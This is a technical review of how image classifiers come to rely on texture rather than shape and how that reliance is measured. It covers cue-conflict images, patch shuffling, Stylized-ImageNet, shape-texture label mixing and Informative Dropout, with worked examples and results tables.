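# Loss, label and architectural methods that reduce texture reliance in image classifiers

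## Texture reliance in image classifiers and how it is measured

An image classifier assigns a probability to each label in a fixed list. Most research on classifiers uses ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Much of it also uses convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small learned filters over the picture and combine the responses layer by layer. These networks often recognize an object by its surface, whereas a person would use its outline. Texture reliance is this dependence on local surface patterns such as fur, skin or fabric.

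The best-known example, from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), is an image of a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People see a cat, but ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN used as the reference network in much of this literature, gave 63.9% of its probability to Indian elephant, 26.4% to indri (a lemur) and 9.6% to black swan, leaving about 0.1% for all other classes, including cats. It classified both source images correctly, giving 71.1% to tabby cat for the ordinary cat photograph and 81.4% to Indian elephant for a patch of skin alone. Across a whole set of such hybrids, people named the shape in 95.9% of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50.

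### Why ordinary training does not favour shape

Classifiers are normally trained to minimise cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The loss depends only on p, not on which image features produced it. If nearly every elephant photograph in the training set shows a large area of wrinkled grey skin, filters that respond to that texture will push p close to 1 on those photographs. The loss then approaches 0, and so does its gradient with respect to the correct label's score, which equals p − 1. This leaves little training signal for learning the elephant's outline, even though an outline detector could reach the same answers.

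Texture seems to predict most ImageNet labels. Geirhos and colleagues point to BagNets, variants of ResNet-50 that Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built so that each feature depends on only a small window of the image. With a window of 9 × 9 pixels, far too small to contain an animal's outline in a 224 × 224 image, a BagNet had the correct label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet validation images. A 33 × 33 window raised this to 86.4%, compared with 92.9% for the unrestricted ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues therefore ask why a CNN should learn much else if textures are sufficient.

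The BagNet result shows that local evidence is enough for most of the task, but not that an ordinary ResNet-50 uses only local evidence. Local evidence is also not always texture, since a 33-pixel window can contain an eye or a beak as well as fur.

### Cue-conflict images and shape bias

A cue-conflict image has the shape of one class and the texture of another. Geirhos and colleagues made theirs from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, in 16 everyday categories such as bear, bottle, clock and truck. They kept only source pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly, because a network that cannot recognize a texture could not use it to classify the combined image. They then used a style-transfer algorithm, which repaints one picture with the surface statistics of another, to produce five images for each of the 16 × 16 pairings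 of shape and texture category, or 1,280 in total. Their analysis excludes the 80 images in which the two categories are the same, such as a bicycle with bicycle texture.

The other three networks also favoured texture, with shape shares of 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet. Ten people viewed each image in the set for a fraction of a second and then clicked one of 16 category icons. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. People's preference for shape persisted in a separate group, which still showed a substantial shape bias when told to ignore the shape and click on the texture.

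There is some reason for caution about the size of the gap, because it evidently depends on how the conflict images are made. In another control, the same researchers cut texture photographs to the silhouettes of objects instead of using style transfer, and the CNNs' texture bias was less pronounced. They consider those results harder to interpret, because shape and texture are less clearly distinct in such images.

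The summary figure is the shape bias:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

N_shape is the number of cue-conflict images for which the answer matches the shape class, and N_texture is the number for which it matches the texture class. For example, a hypothetical network classifies 100 of these images and answers with the shape class on 18, the texture class on 42, and neither on 40, such as "truck" for the elephant-skinned cat. Its shape bias is 18 / (18 + 42), or 30%. The calculation excludes the other 40 answers, so a much worse network that gives 3 shape answers, 7 texture answers and 90 that match neither also has a shape bias of 3 / (3 + 7), or 30%.

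The discarded share can be large. When Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) scored CNNs over the full label list in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, the predictions matched the shape on only 4% of the images and the texture on 21%. Shape bias should therefore be reported together with accuracy.

Papers also differ in how they average. The 2018 formula remains in use, but *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) computes the ratio separately for each category and reports the median. A network that does very well on two or three categories can score differently under this method than under a pooled count, so small differences between scores from different papers mean little.

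### Patch shuffling

The second common measure, shuffling pieces of the image, needs no style transfer. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes cutting the image into k × k pieces, rearranging them at random, and measuring how much accuracy the network loses. Shuffling breaks up the outline but preserves local texture inside each piece, as long as k is not too large. The more accuracy a network loses, the more it is usually taken to rely on the arrangement of the pieces rather than on what is inside them. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) presents both shuffling and cue-conflict images as techniques for evaluating shape bias.

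Shuffling image patches shifts the balance from shape towards texture. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), shuffling the cue-conflict images at 28 × 28 patches lowered the shape bias of a vision-language model, which answers in text, to 8.4%. Adding noise, which removes fine texture, raised it to 89.5%.

Accuracy on shuffled images is harder to defend as a measure of texture reliance. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, tested people and networks on shuffled images and recorded how much of their normal accuracy they kept. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83% on a 3 × 3 grid but only 28% on a 6 × 6 grid, where people kept 76%. Higher accuracy on shuffled images is usually taken to mean greater reliance on texture, so the 6 × 6 result would imply that people rely on texture more than the ResNet-50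 does, the opposite of the cue-conflict result.

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the ResNet-50 depended mainly on local shape, meaning the contours and object parts that a 3 × 3 grid largely preserves but a 6 × 6 grid cuts up. When they smoothed texture away with a filter that preserves edges, the network kept 80% of its accuracy, more than one would expect if it relied mainly on texture. They distinguish preference, which is the cue a classifier follows when two conflict, from reliance, which is how much accuracy it loses when one cue is removed, and they argue that the 2018 experiment measured preference. The distinction seems right, and it matters for any claim that a method "reduces texture reliance". Their percentages need some care, because they took most of their test images from those on which a ResNet-50 was already most confident, which makes the images easy to classify.

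Better training also changed the result substantially. A ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62% on the 6 × 6 grid, and ConvNeXtV2, a more recent CNN, kept 65%. Low accuracy on shuffled images therefore reflects the training recipe as well as the cue the model uses.

Scores on shuffled images also depend on the network's design. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025) reports that most networks did well on these images but the Inception and VGG families and a few others did badly, and it therefore rejects shuffling as a way to isolate texture. Grid size can also make the results misleading. In the 2019 experiments, all networks scored about the same at 8 × 8 because too little information remained for any of them.

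The two measures can also give conflicting results. In *The Shape of Events* (2026), a network that gained a shape bias from style-transfer training lost accuracy under shuffling at about the same rate as an ordinary network. Shuffling is most informative for comparing networks of the same design, tested on the same grid, that differ only in the method under study.

### AdaIN and Stylized-ImageNet

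The style-transfer training in question uses adaptive instance normalization (AdaIN), which Huang and Belongie (2017) introduced in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*. The formula is

AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y)

x stands for the feature maps of the content image, the image whose layout should be kept, and y for those of the style image. A feature map, or channel, is the grid of responses that one filter produces across an image. μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a channel over all positions in one image. The formula subtracts the content channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation, then multiplies by the style channel's standard deviation and adds the style channel's mean.

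Suppose a feature channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in the content photograph, and mean 10 and standard deviation 3 in a painting. A position with response 4 in the photograph is two standard deviations above the mean, so AdaIN changes it to 3 × 2 + 10 = 16. The peak stays in the same place, but its level now comes from the painting. Huang and Belongie give the example of a channel that detects a certain brushstroke. The painting has a high average in that channel, and AdaIN gives the photograph the same high average while keeping the photograph's spatial layout. The feature maps come from an encoder, which is the first layers of a fixed VGG-19 network, and a learned decoder turns the altered maps back into a picture.

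Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet (SIN) by running every ImageNet image through AdaIN once, each time with a painting chosen at random from 79,434, and keeping the original labels. Because the paintings are random, surface pattern no longer predicts the label. BagNets with 9 × 9 windows reach 70.0% top-5 accuracy when trained and tested on ImageNet, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on SIN. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 79.0% on SIN, so the architecture can learn from larger structure when surface pattern doesn't predict the label. They made the cue-conflict test images with a different, slower style-transfer algorithm, so that a good score after SIN training could not come from familiarity with one stylizer.

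### The other test sets

Clean accuracy is top-1 accuracy (the share of images whose highest-scoring label is correct) on unmodified test images from the training distribution, usually the ImageNet validation set. Five other test sets are common in work on texture reliance.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which contains the ImageNet validation images under 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, each at five severities. For each corruption, the network's error rates at the five severities are summed and divided by the same sum for AlexNet. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of these 15 ratios, expressed as a percentage. Lower is better; AlexNet therefore scores 100, and an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 76.7. A network can lower its mCE by making fewer errors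 on all images, including clean ones, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative version that first subtracts the error on clean images.

ImageNet-A (Hendrycks, Zhao et al., 2019, *Natural Adversarial Examples*) contains 7,500 unmodified photographs from 200 classes, selected because ResNet-50 classifiers get them wrong. ImageNet-R (Hendrycks, Dorundo et al., 2020, *The Many Faces of Robustness*) contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-Sketch (Wang, Ge et al., 2019, *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*) contains 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. PACS (Li, Yang et al., 2017, *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*) contains 9,991 images of seven categories in four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches.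 Researchers train a network on some of these domains and test it on one left out of training.

ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and the non-photographic parts of PACS test texture reliance most directly, because their images largely lack natural textures such as fur and skin. Networks misclassify the photographs in ImageNet-A for several reasons, including misleading backgrounds, so higher accuracy on that dataset is weaker evidence of reduced texture reliance.

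### The cost of removing texture from the data

Geirhos and colleagues raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81% by training it on SIN alone. But its top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.13% to 60.18%. Adding the original photographs back to the training set recovers most of this loss. Some loss is expected, because texture is useful evidence in real photographs and a network trained only on SIN has had no chance to learn it. The question is whether changing the labels, loss or architecture can make a classifier less dependent on texture without this loss of accuracy.

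Methods for reducing texture reliance change different parts of the network or its training. Training on mixed images with both a shape label and a texture label changes the target so that neither cue counts as noise. Dropout for repetitive patches switches off activations during training where a patch closely resembles its neighbours. Penalty methods add a loss term that discourages features that make the label predictable from a small region alone; Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-Sketch to test one of these methods. Distillation trains a student network to match the outputs of a teacher that already has a high shape bias. Changes to normalization, activation functions and pooling alter the network's layers, including the channel means and standard deviations that AdaIN swaps.

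## Training on mixed images with both a shape label and a texture label

SIN takes its textures from paintings, which have no ImageNet class. In *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2020) kept the style transfer but took the texture from a second training photograph, which does have a class. They then labelled the mixed image with both classes, so a chimpanzee with a lemon's texture counts mostly as a chimpanzee and partly as a lemon.

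The method still relies on style transfer and keeps texture as a valid cue, so *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) groups it with approaches that treat both shape and texture as important, separately from work that aims to reduce texture bias.

The idea of using both labels came from a smaller experiment with ResNet-18, an 18-layer CNN, on 200 ImageNet classes. Li and colleagues trained one network with labels for only the shape source of each image and another with labels for only the texture source. The two networks were good at different classes. The shape-trained network did well on obelisks but badly on fur coats, while the texture-trained network did well on brain coral but badly on trolleybuses, whose sides carry changing advertisements. Heat maps showed that the networks also relied on different image regions. For one tabby cat, the shape-trained network relied mainly on the head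 and the texture-trained network on the lower body and front legs. Li and colleagues concluded that a single network with both shape and texture features should outperform either of these networks.

### Making the images and their labels

The procedure adds four steps to ordinary training:

1. Draw two training images at random. One supplies the shape and the other the texture.
2. Use AdaIN at half strength to give the first image the texture of the second.
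3. Assign the label γ·y_shape + (1 − γ)·y_texture, with γ = 0.8. Here y_shape and y_texture are lists of 1,000 numbers, with a 1 for the image's class and a 0 for every other class.
4. Pass the mixed images through the network with one set of batch-normalization statistics and the original photographs with another.

The network trains on the original photographs, with their usual labels, and on an equal number of mixed images. The program makes new mixtures throughout training, whereas SIN is a fixed set.

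Half strength means a stylization coefficient α of 0.5, which averages the shape image's own feature maps with the maps that AdaIN produces. In the earlier example, full AdaIN changed a response of 4 to 16, while α = 0.5 changes it to 10. The chimpanzee therefore keeps some of its own fur, which still helps to predict the chimpanzee label. The pressure to learn outlines is presumably weaker than at full strength.

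Batch normalization is a layer that keeps each channel's values in a similar range during training. It computes

BN(x) = a · (x − μ_B) / σ_B + b

μ_B and σ_B are the channel's mean and standard deviation over all positions in all images of the current batch, and a and b are learned numbers. At test time the network uses running averages of μ_B and σ_B from training, so that its answer for one picture does not depend on which other pictures arrive with it.

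Style transfer changes the channel statistics, so mixed images can shift these averages. Suppose a channel has mean 2 on photographs and mean 6 on mixed images, with standard deviation 1 on each. A batch with equal numbers of each has mean 4 and standard deviation √5, or about 2.24. Before scaling by a and shifting by b, a typical photograph's response becomes (2 − 4) / 2.24 = −0.89, and a typical mixed image's becomes +0.89. Much of the channel's range then only separates photographs from mixed images. With separate statistics for each kind of image, both typical responses become 0, and the later layers receive both kinds on the same scale.

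Li and colleagues took this design, called auxiliary batch normalization, from work by Xie and colleagues on training with adversarial images, which contain small changes chosen to cause errors. The network computes its main statistics only from original photographs and its auxiliary statistics only from mixed images. All tests use the main statistics. Both kinds of image pass through the same convolutional filters, so what the network learns from mixed images can still affect how it classifies photographs.

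### What the second label changes

For a label that spreads its weight over several classes (a soft label), cross-entropy becomes a weighted sum. For the chimpanzee with lemon texture it is

L = −γ · log p_chimpanzee − (1 − γ) · log p_lemon

The gradient of the loss with respect to the lemon score (the network's output for lemon before conversion to a probability) is p_lemon − (1 − γ). Training lowers the score when the gradient is positive and raises it when the gradient is negative. The table gives the loss, using natural logarithms, and this gradient for three hypothetical predictions.

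| p_chimpanzee | p_lemon | Loss, γ = 1 | Lemon gradient, γ = 1 | Loss, γ = 0.8 | Lemon gradient, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.51 | +0.30 | 0.65 | +0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.22 | +0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.11 | +0.05 | 0.68 | −0.15 |

With a shape label alone (γ = 1), training pushes the lemon score down in all three cases. With γ = 0.8, it pushes the score down when the lemon probability is above 0.2 and up when it is below 0.2. In the last row, the two values of γ give gradients in opposite directions.

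To reach the lowest possible loss, the network must identify the texture class as well as the shape class. If it recognizes the chimpanzee but not the lemon, it minimizes its loss by assigning 0.8 to chimpanzee and spreading the remaining 0.2 evenly over the other 999 classes, which gives a loss of about 1.88. Recognizing the lemon texture too lowers the loss to 0.50. With γ = 1, identifying the lemon does not reduce the loss for a network that already recognizes the chimpanzee.

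The texture label also discourages the network from giving the shape class a probability above 0.8, as a randomly chosen second label would. Softer targets can improve a classifier by themselves, so an accuracy gain could come from texture recognition, less extreme predictions, or both. Li and colleagues did not separate these effects with a control that keeps the 0.8/0.2 split but draws the second class at random.

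The texture label may also teach the network some shape. Kim and colleagues show cue-conflict images in which the texture contains recognizable contours of the object it came from. If this happened in training, a network could identify the lemon partly by its outline. The problem is probably smaller with AdaIN, because channel statistics cannot encode the lemon's layout, but AdaIN could still strengthen a channel that responds to parts of objects.

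### Accuracy on ordinary photographs

Training with both labels improved clean accuracy for all three networks that Li and colleagues tested. These are the top-1 percentages on ImageNet from the published version of the paper, Li and colleagues (2021):

| Network | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, twice as long | Mixed images, shape label only | Mixed images, texture label only | Mixed images, both labels |
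|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 76.2 | 75.3 | 76.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 77.4 | 78.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.6 | 79.1 | 78.6 | 78.1 | 79.8 |

The double-length column controls for the amount of training, because adding a mixed image for every original doubles the number of training images per epoch (one pass through the data). Longer training did not improve the two smaller networks but gave ResNet-152 an extra 0.5 points. Against this fairer baseline, the paper's headline gain for ResNet-152 falls from 1.2 points to 0.7, compared with gains of 0.5 for ResNet-50 and 0.9 for ResNet-101. The claim that the method works better for larger networks therefore looks weaker than it does against ordinary training.

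The three right-hand columns differ only in the labels. Using both labels instead of the shape label alone adds 0.7 points for ResNet-50, 0.9 for ResNet-101 and 1.2 for ResNet-152. This is good evidence that the second label causes the improvement over ordinary training, but the improvement could come from either the texture information or the softer target.

Nearly all of the method's accuracy advantage over training on stylized images (SIN) alone must come from something other than the texture label. The ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained only on SIN reached 60.2%. With mixed images and shape labels alone, ResNet-50 reaches 76.2%, which covers 16.0 of the 16.7 points between the SIN network and the two-label network.

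The most likely cause is the original photographs. They make up half of the training images, and texture is as useful on them as before, so the network can keep the features that use it. Geirhos and colleagues also recovered most of the lost accuracy by adding photographs back to SIN. Separate batch-normalization statistics probably help too, since tests on ordinary photographs then use statistics from ordinary photographs only. Half-strength stylization may also help, because it leaves the mixed images closer to real ones. Li and colleagues did not remove the separate statistics or vary α in their ImageNet experiments, so how much each contributes is unknown.

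Li and colleagues' small preliminary experiment seems to fit this reading. On the 200-class subset, the shape-trained ResNet-18 had a top-5 accuracy of 73.9%, compared with 88.2% for ordinary training. They took this 14.3-point drop as evidence that relying on a single cue harms recognition. Yet on full ImageNet, the networks trained with only shape labels lost at most 0.2 points. The description of the preliminary experiment mentions only conflict images as training samples. If they did leave out the original photographs, that could explain much of the drop. The two results are not directly comparable, because the network, dataset and accuracy measure also differ.

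### How much texture to put in the label

Li and colleagues chose γ = 0.8 by a search with ResNet-18 on the 200-class subset, then varied it for ResNet-50 on full ImageNet. Accuracy rose steadily to a peak of 77.0% at γ = 0.7, then fell steadily. Every setting from 0.5 to 0.9 beat ordinary training, so the method doesn't need careful tuning, at least for ResNet-50. The best γ puts well over half the weight on the shape label, which makes sense if the shape image still supplies much of the picture at half-strength stylization. The best γ might change with the stylization strength α.

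Blurred object boundaries do more harm in segmentation than in classification because segmentation assigns a class to every pixel. For their segmentation experiment, Li and colleagues reduced α to 0.2 to limit the blurring, raised γ to 0.95, and took the texture from a single object instead of a whole image. DeepLabv3, a segmentation network with a ResNet-101 backbone, reached a mean overlap of 77.6% between predicted and true regions on the PASCAL VOC dataset. This was 1.1 points above ordinary training, while doubling the training length added only 0.2.

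Shape-texture training still improved accuracy when combined with Mixup and CutMix, which already use soft labels. This is some evidence against the softer-target explanation. Mixup averages two images pixel by pixel and averages their labels in the same proportion; Li and colleagues based their own labels on this idea. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and divides the label in proportion to area. On ResNeXt-101, a 101-layer relative of ResNet, adding shape-texture training raised accuracy from 79.9% to 80.5% with Mixup and from 80.5% to 81.2% with CutMix. But the extra mixed images could also have contributed to these gains, and the combined experiments have no version with only shape labels to rule that out.

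A classifier can gain clean accuracy without getting better at recognizing shapes. Li and colleagues also compared their method with a combination of CutMix and MoEx, which swaps the means and standard deviations of feature maps between training images. The combination gave ResNet-50 a clean accuracy of 79.0%, 2.1 points higher than shape-texture training alone, but an accuracy of only 5.0% on stylized ImageNet images, where texture is misleading. Ordinary training reached 7.4% on those images. Shape-texture training was the only method compared that improved on ordinary training in every test.

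### Sketches and materials

Li and colleagues tested the networks on two datasets with little natural texture, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, and on two that require identifying a texture or material. The latter two are Kylberg Texture, which contains close-up images of surfaces, and Flickr Material, which contains photographs of materials. Kylberg has different classes from ImageNet, so they retrained the last layer on it for five epochs and left the other layers unchanged.

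| Test set (accuracy, %) | Ordinary | Both labels | Shape label only | Texture label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.9 | 24.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2 | 40.8 | 40.6 | 36.7 |
| Kylberg Texture | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 99.6 |
| Flickr Material | 74.6 | 75.8 | 73.3 | 79.2 |

The network trained with both labels does much better than the ordinary one on sketches and renditions, and no worse on the texture sets. Shape labels alone account for most of the improvement, 4.1 of the 4.6 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 4.4 of the 4.6 on ImageNet-R.

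The second label has a clearer effect on material recognition. Networks trained with both labels score 75.8% on Flickr Material, 2.5 points more than with the shape label alone but 3.4 points less than with the texture label alone. Kylberg is too easy to distinguish the networks, which all score above 99%. Together, these results suggest that training on mixed images with shape labels improves the network's recognition of outlines, and that adding the texture label keeps it from losing some of its ability to recognize materials.

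Training with both labels can improve shape recognition without making the network much less dependent on texture. The network can learn to detect outlines well and still follow the texture when shape and texture conflict. Tests on sketches cannot reveal this, because sketches contain no competing texture.

### Corruptions, hard photographs and adversarial changes

Li and colleagues also found improvements on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C, stylized ImageNet images and an adversarial test:

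| Network and training | ImageNet-A (accuracy, %) | ImageNet-C (mCE) | Stylized images (accuracy, %) | FGSM (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 2.0 | 75.0 | 7.4 | 17.1 |
| ResNet-50, both labels | 3.5 | 67.5 | 17.4 | 27.4 |
| ResNet-101, ordinary | 5.6 | 69.8 | 9.9 | 23.1 |
| ResNet-101, both labels | 9.1 | 62.2 | 22.0 | 34.4 |
| ResNet-152, ordinary | 7.4 | 67.2 | 11.3 | 25.2 |
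| ResNet-152, both labels | 12.6 | 58.9 | 22.4 | 39.6 |

The ImageNet-C result is the most persuasive. mCE fell by 7.5 to 8.3 points while clean accuracy rose by about one point or less, so better accuracy on clean images cannot explain much of the change. The best corruption results of the time were still noticeably better. DeepAugment with AugMix, a combination of two heavy image-distortion methods, reduced ResNet-50's mCE to 53.6, with clean accuracy of 75.8%.

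The stylized images are a less independent test because AdaIN produced both them and the training mixtures. Part of the gain could come from training on AdaIN's output, even though the test images take their styles from paintings and the training images take theirs from photographs.

On ImageNet-A, ResNet-50's improvement from 2.0% to 3.5% is about 110 more correct answers out of 7,500, and it may not reflect less use of texture. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training, including one from Li and colleagues. Only strongly texture-biased networks showed significant gains on ImageNet-A. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that the misleading cues in those photographs may have more to do with shape.

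The adversarial test needs the most caution. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes an image x in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, so each pixel moves by ε in the direction that locally increases the loss. Li and colleagues set ε to 16/255 of the full pixel range. This attack calculates the gradient only once, at the original image, so a network can resist it and still be vulnerable to an attack that recalculates the gradient after each step.

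Gavrikov and Keuper used projected gradient descent, an iterative attack, with 40 steps. They limited the change to 0.5/255, 32 times smaller than the FGSM budget, because networks without adversarial training are so susceptible. An FGSM accuracy of 39.6% therefore isn't evidence that the two-label ResNet-152 would withstand a serious attack.

FGSM accuracy is also a poor indicator of texture reliance. CutMix with MoEx did poorly on stylized images, but its FGSM accuracy on ResNet-50 was 41.0%, compared with 27.4% for shape-texture training.

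### An independent replication

Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues (2022), in *BiasBed*, retrained ResNet-50 ten times with each of eight training methods, including shape-texture training. They point out that results on unusual images vary widely between runs, and even between neighbouring epochs of one run, so a single number can be misleading. Their ImageNet results support the original claim. At the epoch with the best validation accuracy in each run, shape-texture training reached 74.4% and ordinary training 73.8%, with standard deviations between runs of 0.1 and 0.2. Averaging the last 30 epochs instead gives 74.0% and 73.3%.

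The replication used weaker networks than the original, whose ordinary ResNet-50 reached 76.4%. The appendix to the published version, *BiasBed* (2023), gives a common default recipe of 100 epochs with a learning rate of 0.0001, which may explain the difference. The gain was similar despite the change of recipe, at 0.6 points compared with the original 0.5, which is somewhat reassuring. On ImageNet-R, the gain was 4.6 points in both studies, though absolute scores again differed. The ImageNet-A gain was smaller, from 2.0% to 2.7%.

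Kalischek and colleagues nevertheless found no statistically significant difference from ordinary training. They used the Nemenyi test, which ranks the eight methods on each dataset and compares their average ranks. The p-value for shape-texture training against ordinary training was 0.211 over all ten datasets, and 0.505 when they left out the datasets made in the same way as some method's training images. Both values are far above their threshold of 0.05.

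This result is limited evidence because the test checks whether one method consistently ranks above another across only a handful of quite different datasets. It also found no significant difference between ordinary training and training on stylized images alone, although the latter cut ImageNet accuracy from 73.8% to 55.9% and raised accuracy on cue-conflict images from 22.2% to 53.7%. Large gains and losses partly cancel in the average rank. Kalischek and colleagues warn that a non-significant result does not prove two methods equal. The 0.6-point gap in clean accuracy over ten runs is three times the larger standard deviation, which makes it hard to attribute to chance.

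The cue-conflict images are a better test of how much the method changes the network's preference, because they were made with a different stylizer from the training images. Shape-texture training raised accuracy on them from 22.2% to 28.9%, about a fifth of the increase from training on stylized images alone.

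## Dropping activations from repetitive image patches

*Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced Informative Dropout (InfoDrop), which switches off activations during training where a small patch of the image closely resembles the patches around it. An activation is the response of one filter at one position. Unlike shape-texture training, InfoDrop doesn't change the images or labels that the network receives.

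InfoDrop is a variant of dropout, a technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training so that the network does not depend too heavily on any one. Ordinary dropout gives every activation the same chance of removal, but InfoDrop is more likely to remove activations from repetitive patches, because texture tends to repeat over short distances. For example, a patch of fur is predictable from the fur next to it, so InfoDrop is more likely to drop its activations than those from the tip of an ear, which looks unlike its surroundings.

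Self-information measures this predictability. It is the negative logarithm of a patch's probability given its neighbours, so it is low for a repetitive patch and high for an unusual one. Shi and colleagues took the idea from research on eye movements, which found that people tend to look at regions with high self-information.

An edge detector is a simpler way to find shape, but it also responds to strong texture. When Shi and colleagues ran one on ten stylized versions of a photograph, its output changed with the style and sometimes lost the picture's content, while the self-information maps stayed mostly the same.

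### Measuring how repetitive a patch is

A filter computes each activation from a small patch of the layer's input. InfoDrop compares that patch, p, with every patch p′ in a square neighbourhood centred on it. The square extends R positions in each direction, so it contains (2R + 1)² patches, including p itself. Shi and colleagues used R = 3 throughout, which gives 49 patches.

The method treats these patches as samples from one probability distribution. It estimates the probability of p with a kernel density estimate, which adds up how similar p is to each sample:

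S(p) = Σ exp(−‖p − p′‖² / 2h²)

I(p) = −log S(p) + constant

The term ‖p − p′‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the values in the two patches. The bandwidth h sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and Shi and colleagues kept it at 1. An identical patch adds 1 to S, and a very different patch adds almost nothing. S therefore ranges from 1, when p resembles none of its neighbours, to 49, when all the patches are identical.

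Each activation then gets a drop weight proportional to exp(−I/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. Since I is −log S plus a constant, the weight is proportional to S^(1/T).

Take a patch of clear sky in a neighbourhood of 49 identical patches, counting itself. Its S is 49. Now take a patch on an edge that matches only itself and lies at squared distance 8 from the other 48. Each of those 48 adds exp(−8/2), or 0.018, so S is about 1.88. At T = 1 the flat patch has 49/1.88, or about 26, times the drop weight of the edge patch. The ratio depends strongly on the temperature:

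| Temperature T | Drop weight of the flat patch relative to the edge patch |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 680 |
| 1 | 26 |
| 3 | 3.0 |
| Infinite | 1 |

At infinite temperature, all the weights are equal and InfoDrop becomes ordinary dropout. At very low temperatures, it removes only the most repetitive patches in the image. With T = 0.03, a patch with S = 40 is still quite repetitive, but its drop weight is about 870 times smaller than that of a patch with S = 49.

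### Choosing which activations to drop

For each channel separately, the program scales the drop weights to sum to 1 and uses them as probabilities to draw r₀ × N positions at random, where N is the number of positions in the channel. It then sets the activations at those positions to zero.

Shi and colleagues used values of r₀ up to 2.0. Values above 1 do not drop every activation, because the program draws positions with replacement and repeat draws have no effect. If r₀ is 1.5 and all the weights are equal, the chance that any one of the N positions is never drawn is (1 − 1/N)^(1.5N). This is close to e^(−1.5), or 0.22, so the program drops about 78% of the activations.

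Unequal weights lead to more repeated draws, so fewer activations are dropped. If half the positions are like the flat patch above and half like the edge patch, setting r₀ = 1.5 and T = 1 drops about 94% of the flat activations and 10% of the edge activations, or 52% overall.

The number of draws does not depend on what the image shows. If fur fills the whole image and every patch is equally repetitive, the weights are equal and InfoDrop acts as ordinary dropout. It can preferentially drop texture only when the image also contains less repetitive patches.

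After this training, Shi and colleagues removed InfoDrop and fine-tuned the network on clean images. Fine-tuning corrects the batch-normalization averages, which were computed from feature maps with many zeros and do not suit the complete feature maps at test time. With InfoDrop removed, any preference for shape at test time must lie in the learned filters. However, texture helps to predict the label again during fine-tuning, so this step could undo part of the effect. The paper does not compare the network before and after fine-tuning.

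### Accuracy on shuffled images

To test texture reliance directly, Shi and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on the photographs in PACS and tested them on photographs whose patches had been shuffled. Both networks recognized at least 99.8% of the intact photographs.

| Grid | Ordinary training (accuracy, %) | InfoDrop (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 99.16 | 95.37 |
| 3 × 3 | 97.60 | 89.03 |
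| 4 × 4 | 92.99 | 79.90 |

The two networks have the same design, so the comparison is fair. At 4 × 4, the InfoDrop network's accuracy was about 20 points lower than on intact photographs, while the ordinary network's was about 7 points lower. InfoDrop evidently made the network depend more on how the pieces are arranged.

Shuffling also creates sharp edges where the rearranged pieces meet. These edges look unlike their surroundings, and InfoDrop trains the network on patches of that kind. Some of the lost accuracy could therefore come from the edges distracting the network.

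### Sketches, cartoons and paintings

Shi and colleagues also trained a network on each PACS domain and tested it on all four. Each entry gives ResNet-18's accuracy without and then with InfoDrop, in percent:

| Trained on | Tested on photographs | Tested on art | Tested on cartoons | Tested on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 99.88 → 99.82 | 66.21 → 68.70 | 24.15 → 30.67 | 33.60 → 48.36 |
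| Art | 96.71 → 96.83 | 96.46 → 96.66 | 59.77 → 61.22 | 56.35 → 57.16 |
| Cartoons | 86.41 → 85.57 | 69.29 → 68.85 | 99.53 → 99.57 | 64.85 → 69.66 |
| Sketches | 32.34 → 44.25 | 27.34 → 31.57 | 43.81 → 50.00 | 99.47 → 99.62 |

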